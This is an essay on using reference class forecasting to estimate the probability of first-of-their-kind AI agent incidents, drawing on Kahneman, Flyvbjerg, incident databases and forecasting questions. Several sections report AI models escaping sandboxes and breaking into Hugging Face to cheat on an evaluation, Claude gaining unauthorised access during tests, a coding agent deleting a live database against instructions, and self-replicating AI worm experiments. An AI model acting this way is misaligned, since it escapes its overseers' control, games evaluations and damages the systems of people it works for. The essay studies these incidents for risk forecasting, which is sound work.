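# Choosing reference classes to forecast first-of-their-kind AI agent incidents

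## Why events without precedent are hard to forecast from past frequencies

Reference class forecasting uses the record of similar past cases to estimate how likely an event is, how long a task will take, or what it will cost. Life insurers estimate death rates this way, and in 2004 the British government began requiring the method for large transport projects.

The method is harder to apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction. A user might ask an agent to book a holiday, leaving it to compare flights, fill in the booking forms and pay. Agents sometimes fail in ways that nobody has seen before, as when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A first-of-its-kind incident is a harmful or nearly harmful event that, at a stated level of description,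 belongs to a type with no earlier recorded case. A forecaster estimating the probability of such an incident has no past cases to count and must use the frequencies of other events.

### Basic terms

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to an event to help estimate its probability. To forecast whether tomorrow's train will be late, someone might use every train on that line so far this year. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in the class, per case or per unit of exposure. If 12 of 100 trains ran late, the base rate is 12%.

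Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened. Someone who drives 30,000 kilometres a year has three times as much exposure to road accidents as someone who drives 10,000, so a year without a crash is better evidence that the first person drives safely. The unit of exposure might be agent-hours for AI agents, and is usually reactor-years for nuclear power.

The hazard rate is the chance of the event per unit of time or exposure, given that it has not happened yet. For example, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of Jacob Steinhardt's book on forecasting, uses a death rate of about 5.1% a year for a 78-year-old man, which compounds to roughly 15% over three years.

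Forecasters also distinguish the outside view, which starts from the frequency of similar cases, from the inside view, which starts from the causes at work in the particular case. A homeowner estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take could ask the neighbours how long theirs took (the outside view) or add up the days the plumber and the tiler will need (the inside view).

### Where the method came from

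*Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the US Department of Defense, separates "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about how similar cases turned out. When forecasting a new novel's sales, the author and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

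The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of overruns. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. Planners who consider the mishaps one by one rarely realize that the combined risk is so high. They can avoid the calculation by asking how long such buildings usually take, because the completion times of earlier buildings already include delays from strikes and late deliveries. Those times also include delays from mishaps that no planner would have thought to list, a point Flyvbjerg stresses in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022).

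In the 1970s, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. Its members, including Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development, guessed that they needed between one and a half and two and a half more years. Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls that close match a fluke and does not count it as evidence. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of the right range, which the team's own guesses had missed entirely.

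Kahneman and Tversky also turned the idea into arithmetic. The forecaster starts from the class average and moves toward their own guess only as far as such guesses deserve:

estimate = class average + r × (own guess − class average)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when the predictions are worthless and 1 when they are perfect. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert to an r of about 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had tested the procedure systematically.

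Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on large construction projects, supplied the data that made reference class forecasting usable in practice. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference classes of 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels, all completed and with known costs. Half of the rail projects had overrun their budgets by more than about 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The first practical use of the method was in October 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had added 25% for surprises to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants reviewing the plan applied the rail figures instead, which didn't require them to predict specific problems. They estimated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

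Forecasting from past frequencies depends on a supply of finished cases of the same kind. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave a range they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their ranges missed about as often as they should. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and feedback. A forecaster who sees the same pattern of indicators hundreds of times, and finds out the next day what followed, learns how often each outcome occurs.

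### The reference class problem

A forecaster with plenty of data must still choose a reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the term its technical meaning. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he treated probability as a relation between a reference class of events, such as casts of a die, and an "attribute class", such as casts that show a six. On this account, a probability stated without a reference class is shorthand, acceptable only when the context makes the class obvious.

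The context often does not determine which reference class to use. A single event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have discussed it since at least 1866, when the English logician John Venn published *The Logic of Chance*.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo that 99% of the crowd entered without paying. Only 10% of the former Boy Scouts and a third of the Canadians failed to pay. The probability that Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, failed to pay is therefore 0.99, 0.10 or 0.33, depending on the class used. The class that fits him best, Canadian former Boy Scouts, has no other members, so it provides no frequency to use. In general, the problem arises when a case belongs to classes A and B, neither of which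 contains the other, and P(outcome | A) differs from P(outcome | B). Collecting more data makes each frequency more exact, but it doesn't show which one applies to Alfred.

Even a much smaller gap between estimates can matter. In November 2021 Steinhardt used base rates to estimate the chance that Joe Biden would still be US president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Excluding presidents who left office earlier in their terms than Biden had already served gives 92%, and the death rate for a man of his age gives 85%. The implied chances of an early departure are 16%, 8% and 15%, a twofold spread that matters when forecasting a rare harm, because the small probability is the one of interest. Being free to choose the reference class can also bias the forecast. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump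 a 3% chance in 2016 after placing him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president".

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rule fails in Alfred's position, where two classes have good data but their overlap has none. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn notes that most philosophers follow Reichenbach in holding that no inference is possible in such cases, but argues that they are wrong. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because the main rival accounts of probability each face a version of it. For example, someone who regards probabilities as personal degrees of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide those beliefs.

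### What changes when the event is new

With a common kind of event, the forecaster can get many more cases by including slightly less similar ones. In another of Roth and Tolbert's examples, an insurer has no past customer identical to a woman called Alice, but it may have many of similar age, weight and medical history. With a first-of-its-kind incident, the closest class has zero cases by definition, and broadening it slightly usually leaves it at or near zero. Zero cases do not mean zero probability, but the rules for estimating a probability from an empty record require a count of the occasions on which the event could have happened. The forecaster has to keep broadening the class until it includes other technologies. An analog class is a reference class taken from another technology or field because the event has no earlier cases. Computer worms are one candidate. There are many worms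 to count, but they differ from AI agents in ways that may well affect how often things go wrong.

The publisher's formula also can't be used here, because it needs a class average, which is now missing, and a value for r, which the forecaster would ordinarily get by comparing old predictions with their outcomes. Roth and Tolbert have a remedy for people who make many predictions. If two models give different risks for thousands of hospital patients, an analyst can check what happened to the patients on whom the models differ and correct whichever model was off. Roth and Tolbert accept that this does not help with a single forecast, so it does not help with forecasting a first incident, which happens only once.

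Venn harshly criticized writers who have no experience of a subject, assume "a fictitious experience" and then fall into confusion and dispute. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions, such as when a cure for leukemia would be found, were "essentially unique" and left the expert with only singular information, meaning evidence about the particular case.

Flyvbjerg is much more suspicious of claims to uniqueness. He grants that a truly unique project would make the outside view impossible, but doubts that any exist. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. For all 59 projects that scored seven or more out of ten, the researchers found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager at a logistics company gave a ten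 to the first Czech installation of a standard software package that the company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites. Kahneman and Lovallo described the same tendency to treat problems as unique in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

The IT survey is weak evidence here because a warehouse system in a new country is very different from a new kind of accident. The same article has a closer example from nuclear power. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, which had no precedent at the time. The official proposed using Flyvbjerg's figures on roads, bridges and railways as a floor, assuming that nuclear work would carry greater cost risks, and raising the estimate as experience came in. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested something similar for estimating England's future share of the world market in a new kind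 of urban transport, another question without direct data. They advised looking at England's share across other advanced technologies and adjusting from there.

So forecasters can borrow a figure from a distant reference class. The Swedish plan had an advantage, however, because the official had good reason to think the borrowed figure was too low. With AI agents, it is often unclear whether a rate taken from computer worms or chemical plants is too high or too low. Flyvbjerg conceded in 2006 that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent.

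### The date of the first event and the frequency afterwards

People who ask about a new kind of incident may want to know when the first one will happen, or how often such incidents will happen after that. If the hazard rate is steady, both answers follow from that rate. For example, a 10% chance per year means an average wait of ten years for the first incident, and about one incident per decade after that.

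The rate of AI agent incidents is unlikely to stay constant, because exposure grows as companies use more agents. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident starts at 1% and doubles each year as agent activity doubles. The chance of a first incident within five years is about 28%, compared with 5% if the yearly chance had stayed at 1%. A forecast of when the first incident will happen therefore depends heavily on how fast exposure grows and when agents become capable of causing one.

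After the first incident, frequency depends more on how people react. Developers may fix the vulnerability, or attackers may copy the technique. Investigators who now know what to look for may also find cases they would have missed before, so the count can rise even if the underlying rate does not. An analog class may be informative about either the time to the first incident or the frequency afterwards, but nearly useless for the other. For example, decades of accident statistics from an established industry give a fair idea of the long-run rate, but little idea of how long the first accident took to happen.

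A forecaster first has to write down what would count as the event and check what has already been recorded, since an incident that is new under one description may be ordinary under a broader one. The next steps are to choose analogous classes of events, test whether they fit, and examine the records of computer worms, trading-software failures and industrial accidents. The forecaster can then estimate a probability and revise it as results come in from capability tests and near misses, which are events that went part of the way to an incident and stopped. How far to trust the estimate is partly an empirical question, because forecasting tournaments have already scored many people's answers to questions without precedent.

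## Defining the event and counting what has already been recorded

If a forecaster looks for comparisons before defining the event, the comparisons tend to shape the definition. Someone who begins with the history of computer worms will probably end up forecasting something much like a worm. A vague definition also makes it too easy to decide afterwards that the forecast was right.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template for such questions, inspired by one that doctors use to frame clinical questions. It has four parts: the people or systems concerned, what exposes them to the risk, the event to count, and the period. A question in this form might be "Among AI agents that can reach the internet, how many enter a computer system without its owner's permission in a calendar year?" Unlike "Will an AI agent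 go rogue?", this wording names the exposure, and two readers would mostly agree on what to count.

### One event at three levels of description

One feared incident is an AI agent spreading copies of itself across other people's computers. The same event can be described more broadly as an agent entering a computer system outside its own environment, or more broadly still as an agent doing something that nobody authorised. Only some of these three descriptions match earlier cases.

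There are already recorded cases of unauthorised acts to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), covers models that escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and broke into outside services. It also mentions attempts to phish and plant malware, and notes that some of the attacks did no damage.

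The first public cases of AI agents breaking into systems on their own are recent. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) opened in December 2024 and resolved No at the end of that month. On 21 July 2026, Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that two of its models had hacked their way out of a controlled environment and into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs nine days after the Hugging Face disclosure and found three incidents in which its model, Claude, had reached the open internet from a testing partner's environment and gained unauthorised access to production systems. The reference class for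 such break-ins was therefore empty for a forecaster in 2024 and now contains at least four cases.

There still seem to be no recorded cases of AI agents copying themselves widely. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a worm that runs on a freely available AI model, but the researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments with cheap Android TV boxes, which suggested that small models may soon be able to find suitable devices, set them up to run AI and spread across them. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) notes that the research does not show that an autonomous AI worm is at large.

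*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a borderline case, a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models to hijack and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Recruiting other agents is different from copying itself, but a loosely worded question could treat them as the same thing.

Broader descriptions cover more recorded cases, but those cases are less informative about the event people fear. For example, agents can't copy themselves across strangers' computers more often than break-ins occur, since every such outbreak involves break-ins. That upper limit may be far too high to be useful on its own, and the forecaster still has to estimate what fraction of break-ins would lead to spreading.

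Mengesha and colleagues suggest checking whether a description is too narrow by comparing how many recorded cases match it fully with how many match it partly. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. A high ratio of partial to full matches suggests that the question may need to be broader. A first-of-its-kind incident has no full matches, but the forecaster may have good reason to keep the question narrow. The partial matches then provide a list of the nearest recorded cases.

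### Writing the resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecasting question came out yes or no. Bad criteria can leave a question without an answer, and even questions from professional writers often end in dispute or annulment. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) invited forecasts of when people would first use such a system to do "significant real-world harm". Auto-GPT was an early program that let a language model work through a task step by step on its own. The median forecast was May 2024, with a 75% chance by January 2025. The question was still unresolved in 2025. Its title alone does not specify how much harm is significant or how much of the work the agent has to do.

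The threshold for harm can completely change the event being forecast. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* counted an incident as "serious" if it caused a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* required more than $100 million in damage during 2026, a thousand times as much, and stood at 25% in May 2026.

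Details of the definition can determine whether the Hugging Face break-in counts. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with the public models. Whether the damage reaches $100,000 depends on whether the cost of the investigation is included. The same 2025 Manifold question has a separate category for cybersecurity incidents, which has no money threshold and includes "granting access to protected systems".

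*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that lawmakers have also set different thresholds. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, but some kinds of deception by a model are reportable before anyone is harmed. An earlier version of New York's law set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hardly any AI incident so far would come near that threshold, so a forecaster who adopted it would have almost nothing to count. A low threshold produces cases sooner, although many will be minor.

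The criteria must also specify how much human involvement is allowed. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* mentions a 2018 attack in which an AI controlled a network of hijacked computers and helped a hacker reach the data of more than three million TaskRabbit users. The attack does not count because the question requires the AI to act without human guidance. A question that allowed human direction would already have a case from 2018, and its natural comparisons would include ordinary cybercrime. For a question that covers only agents acting against their operators' wishes, industrial accidents may be a better comparison.

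Forecasters also have to decide whether events during testing count. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is about "a deployed AI system". OpenAI (2026) describes the pre-release model in the Hugging Face break-in as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. The best-known break-in by an AI agent might therefore not count, even though the agent entered a real company's computers. Excluding tests makes sense for demonstrations on dummy systems, but for break-ins it would be better to ask whether the target was real.

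Someone must also confirm that the event happened. Some questions leave this to "credible sources", and others name particular organisations or leave it to the person who wrote the question. Requiring confirmation turns one uncertain event into two:

P(yes) = P(event happens) × P(confirmation by the deadline, given that it happened)

This assumes that nobody confirms an event that did not happen. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm..."*, for example, is about whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face also took OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September 2026, the forecast for confirmation was 7%. If forecasters thought a theft had an even chance of coming to light by the deadline, that would imply a 14% chance that it happened. The gap between the two figures is likely to be widest where only the developer has the relevant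 logs.

Finally, the criteria should state whether the deadline applies to the event or to its disclosure. The break-in at Hugging Face came before the company announced it, and OpenAI said the agent was its own five days after that announcement, on 21 July. A question about break-ins by OpenAI models with a deadline of 20 July would resolve yes if the deadline applied to the break-in and no if it applied to OpenAI's statement. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor with an AI-written summary, dates the break-in to 22 July, after both announcements. A difference of a few days rarely matters to a forecast of several years, but some incidents stay hidden for much longer, and a forecaster estimating a hazard rate needs to know when they happened.

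### The question about an AI that spreads like a virus

Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* is a more careful attempt to define an event without precedent. It comes out yes if, according to credible sources, a system based on a large language model or similar "replicates itself onto 50 or more devices" before 1 January 2030. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a market that follows the same rules, reproduces the fine print:

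- The copying "must not rely on continued human control". A victim may click on a link, and the system may send data back to its maker, but a system that needs a further signal from its maker to keep spreading does not count.
- Both accidents and deliberate releases count.
- At least one of the copies must be running and must have copied itself in turn, so one machine sending out 50 dormant copies is not enough.
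- At least ten of the devices must belong to a different person or company. If 41 of exactly 50 infected devices had the same owner, the answer would be no.

These conditions settle most of the choices above. An outbreak among a laboratory's own TV boxes would not meet the ownership condition. A harmless outbreak would count, because there is no damage threshold. Accidents and deliberate releases both count, so the forecaster has to estimate each separately, probably with different comparison classes, and combine the results. Malware writers have a long record of releasing worms on purpose, but that record is little help in estimating how often an agent would start copying itself against its developer's wishes.

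At least one important case remains unclear. Many agents consist of a small program that sends requests to a model in a company's data centre. If the program copied itself onto 50 laptops while the model stayed there, would the AI system have replicated itself? People who would count this as replication should expect the event sooner, because a small program is much easier to copy than the weights of a capable model. Such a program would also be more like older computer worms than a system that copied its weights.

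Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* sounds similar but is much easier to satisfy, so forecasts for the two questions are not interchangeable. Any malicious virus that contains a neural network and spreads across users' hardware would qualify, with no minimum number of devices. The question's creator decides what evidence is convincing.

The Metaculus question had no forecasts when it appeared in early 2025. It cannot resolve to "no" until 2030, and the 2026 experiments with AI worms do not meet the conditions for a "yes". The Manifold market stood at 82% in both January and April 2025, with only 17 traders in January and 18 in April. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers many markets, so it is weak support for the accuracy of a single market with few traders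 and a deadline years away.

Another forecast gives a further reason to distrust the 82%. On Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), 14 forecasters in July 2025 gave a 75% chance that an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment by May 2030. Spreading across other people's devices would normally involve such access, so the narrower event had a higher probability than the broader one, and by an earlier date. The wordings do not match perfectly, since a worm built for the open internet might not be leaving its designated environment, and different people made the forecasts. Even so, the two figures are hard to reconcile. The 75% may have been the less accurate one, because the same forecasters gave only a 25% chance of unauthorised access by the end of January 2027, and the Hugging Face break-in happened six months before that.

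### How AI incident databases collect their cases

The closest thing to a direct reference class for AI agent incidents is the record of AI incidents in general. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on volunteers. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both collections include deepfakes, wrongful arrests and chatbot scandals as well as failures by agents.

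The OECD monitor has over six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, and the difference in their definitions does not explain why. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as well as harm, while the OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm. The AI Incident Database would therefore have more incidents if definitions were the only difference.

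Most of the difference probably comes from how the two collections gather and group reports. The AI Incident Database receives reports from the public, mainly news articles, and human editors group them into separate incidents. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software works in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event published more than four days apart can become separate entries. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends and possible vulnerabilities.

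Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The Hugging Face break-in also appears in at least two OECD entries, one from July and one from August 2026, so a forecaster counting break-ins has to read the entries and merge duplicates by hand.

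Counts from the AI Incident Database also need care, because one entry can cover a single victim or thousands. In the same study, 12 entries for 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries that covered large numbers of conversations. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people, counts as one incident or many. If an agent broke into 50 companies in a weekend, counting each break-in separately instead of counting them all as one incident could change the base rate fiftyfold.

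### What the databases miss

An incident enters these databases only if someone notices it, recognises AI as a cause, keeps a record and makes it public. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims to reach the databases most often. A chatbot's shocking reply may be in the news within hours, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes may never be reported.

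This bias affects the levels of description differently. News outlets will almost certainly cover an agent breaking into a famous company if the company discloses it, but they probably won't cover an agent deleting the wrong folder at a small firm. A forecaster who used the databases to estimate what share of unauthorised acts turn into break-ins would get too high a figure, because so many of the minor acts are missing.

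Articles about an incident may also appear months or years after it, so a database's count for the latest year is usually too low. Forecasters can correct for a typical delay, but a new kind of incident doesn't have one, and investigators may not yet know what to look for.

Many incidents stay private. Anthropic's three break-ins became public because the company searched its own records and published the result. If any of them happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, the first publicly known case was not the first to occur. Companies can also miss incidents in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. New legal duties to report may not help outsiders much, since neither the EU's rules nor California's require the authorities to publish individual reports.

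Even a perfect list of incidents would not include the exposure needed to turn a count into a rate, and a count alone can mislead. For example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated from public usage figures that US users had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they rest mostly on OpenAI's data for ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to other chatbots. Still, the number of bad responses could well have risen while the rate fell.

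The same researchers could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks because attackers don't report how often they try, and failed attempts go unrecorded. Anthropic's review is a rare case with both the number of incidents and the number of runs. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Applying that rate to agents at work in ordinary businesses would be a mistake, because their tasks, permissions and safeguards are different. The runs may also have varied a good deal in length and in how easily the model could reach the internet.

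### Forecasting the number of recorded incidents

The databases are good enough to support a forecast of their own growth. A team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict how many incidents it would record each year up to 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of rare events, in which the expected number grows by a constant factor each year. They let that factor change around 2021, when the count began to rise faster, and gave recent years more weight. Because the latest year was incomplete, they scaled up its count using the usual monthly pattern of reporting. They then used a logistic regression to divide the yearly total among seven areas of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use, and ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to produce a range.

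They predicted that 6 to 11 times as many incidents would be recorded each year by 2030, which is growth of roughly 43% to 62% a year over five years. Malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI system safety grew fastest.

The team tested the method on 2022 to 2024 by training the model on earlier years and comparing its predictions with what happened, and with a simple baseline that carried the recent average forward. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. That is encouraging for short-term forecasts, though three test years are very few. The model assumes that incidents happen independently and that growth continues without levelling off. Copycat attacks would break the first assumption, and the team accepted that growth would probably slow once most people and companies were using AI.

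The forecast also predicts only the incidents that the database will record, and that number depends on the people who add them. The team noted that a single person had compiled half of the reports. If that person stopped, or if journalists lost interest in AI failures, the count could fall even as failures rose. If the use of AI grew by more than 62% a year, an elevenfold increase in incidents would still mean fewer incidents per use.

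The trend doesn't show what fraction of future incidents will be of a new kind, which is the most important number for forecasting them. The model's seven areas are too broad to provide it. An agent that copied itself around the world would probably fall under system safety or malicious use, among hundreds of other entries.

Suppose the number of incidents added to the AI Incident Database each year grows 6 to 11 times, from 233 for 2024 to about 1,400 to 2,600. If one incident in 10,000 were an agent spreading widely, the chance of at least one such outbreak in a year would be about 13% to 23%. If the fraction were one in a million, the chance would be below 0.3%. We can't tell from the record so far which fraction is closer to the truth, because a database of 1,460 incidents would most likely contain no such outbreak in either case.

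## How to choose comparison classes and test whether they fit

Forecasters who borrow a rate from another field have many fields to choose from, and if they look at the rates before choosing, they can get almost any answer. They can reduce this risk by listing the candidate fields and checking how well each one fits before they compute any rates.

### Listing the candidates

Forecasters can find candidate classes by splitting the feared event into steps and looking for other things that have gone through them. An agent that spreads across strangers' computers has to get into a machine, copy itself, and keep going until people stop it. Computer worms have done all of this. Epidemics and invasive species also spread by copying, though not through software. Trading programs don't copy themselves, but some have lost large sums before anyone switched them off. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors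 are also candidates, because their parts can fail together in ways the operators did not expect.

A list of candidate comparison classes contains only what people have already seen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They suggest that one group write detailed stories of disasters that have never happened, and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Such stories could also help forecasters find more candidates, since they may recognise a step in a story from another field.

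Some evidence suggests that listing analogies in an orderly way improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. The experts listed similar cases, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast, so the experts could not adjust it at the last step. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Experts who worked without the procedure were right 32% of the time, which was little better than chance. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, although those people may have known more to begin with. Picking the right outcome from a short list is also easier than estimating a rate.

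A long list is probably better than a short one. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer) found, in a study of private-equity investments, that a whole reference class of analogies worked better than a few the decision maker already knew well.

### Five tests of fit

It helps to check five things about each candidate class: whether it shares a mechanism with the feared event, whether its exposure can be counted, how complete its record is, how fast harm spreads compared with how fast people respond, and how defenders adapt. Marking each as a pass, a partial pass or a fail is enough, because finer grades would suggest more precision than these judgments have. Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because a class with no measure of exposure cannot supply a rate, however well it does on the other checks.

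The old events should **share a causal mechanism** with the new one. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue about forecasting, one character complains that his opponent is generalising across "wholly different processes with different internal mechanisms", and says that Kahneman, by contrast, generalised over things almost as alike as flips of one coin. By this test, computer worms are a suitable comparison for an agent that copies itself, since each copy of a worm can make more without anyone's help. Deepfake scandals involve AI and take up many entries in the incident databases, but they don't fit because a person decides to make and post each fake.

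A comparison class can fit one kind of event but not another. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after users had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Computer worms are little help in estimating how often agents will do this. Accidents at industrial plants may be a closer match, but only a partial one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance most of the ways their systems fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI.

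One test of a comparison class is whether its exposure can be counted. Nuclear power passes because the number of reactors and their years of operation are public. The registry that Kumar and colleagues built fails because it holds 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026 but no matching count of agents or of the tasks they carried out. In 336 of the records a generative AI system took the action itself, and 24% of those involved real harm. That share mostly reflects how many harmless demonstrations researchers chose to publish, rather than the chance of harm. It rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

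**Completeness.** The record of fatal airliner crashes is close to complete, because such crashes are nearly impossible to hide and governments investigate almost all of them. NASA also collects voluntary reports of safety problems from people in aviation, but it states that these cannot be used to estimate how often such problems occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported. They are still useful for learning how things go wrong.

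If a forecaster knows roughly what share of events reached the record, the correction is simple:

true rate = recorded rate ÷ share of events recorded

If a record includes between 10% and 50% of events, the true rate is 2 to 10 times the recorded rate. That range may be wider than the difference between the rates of two competing reference classes.

**A comparison class for a fast AI incident should consist of events that also unfold faster than people can respond.** If an outbreak starts with one copy and doubles every hour, it reaches about 1,000 copies after 10 hours and about a million after 20. A class in which people usually have time to react will therefore understate how large a fast incident can get, although it may still be a fair guide to how often incidents begin. Trading software passes this test because it can place orders in a fraction of a second, while people need minutes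 to work out what is wrong. The extinction of large mammals after humans reached new continents fails because it took tens of thousands of years.

A comparison class should involve attackers and defenders who respond to each other much as attackers and agent developers probably will. Computer worms pass this test. Companies fix the flaw that a worm used, and the next attacker looks for another, so the rate of incidents in any period depends on how well defenders were doing at the time. Asteroid impacts fail the test because asteroids don't change course when astronomers study them, so the past frequency of impacts is a good guide to the future.

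The defenders' level of experience matters too. An industry that has investigated accidents for decades has already fixed its most common faults, so its recent record may underestimate the incident rate in the first years of a technology that people are still learning to control. The industry's own early years would be a better match, if records of them exist.

Forecasters should usually drop a class that fails on mechanism. They can still use one that fails on exposure or completeness to identify what might go wrong and in what order. When a class fails only on speed or adaptation, they often know whether the borrowed rate is too high or too low and can adjust it. The Swedish official who used road and rail overruns as a floor for nuclear costs planned a similar adjustment.

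### Choosing by cause: the history of catastrophes

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* is a good example of choosing classes by what causes the events in them. Steinhardt, an AI researcher, gathered lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and systems of forced labour, and measured each event by the share of humanity it killed. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, he estimated a rate of about 0.2% a year, or a 5% chance over 25 years. The count starts in 1500 partly because older records are patchy, but catastrophes still seem to become more frequent in the 1900s, probably because people recorded more of them.

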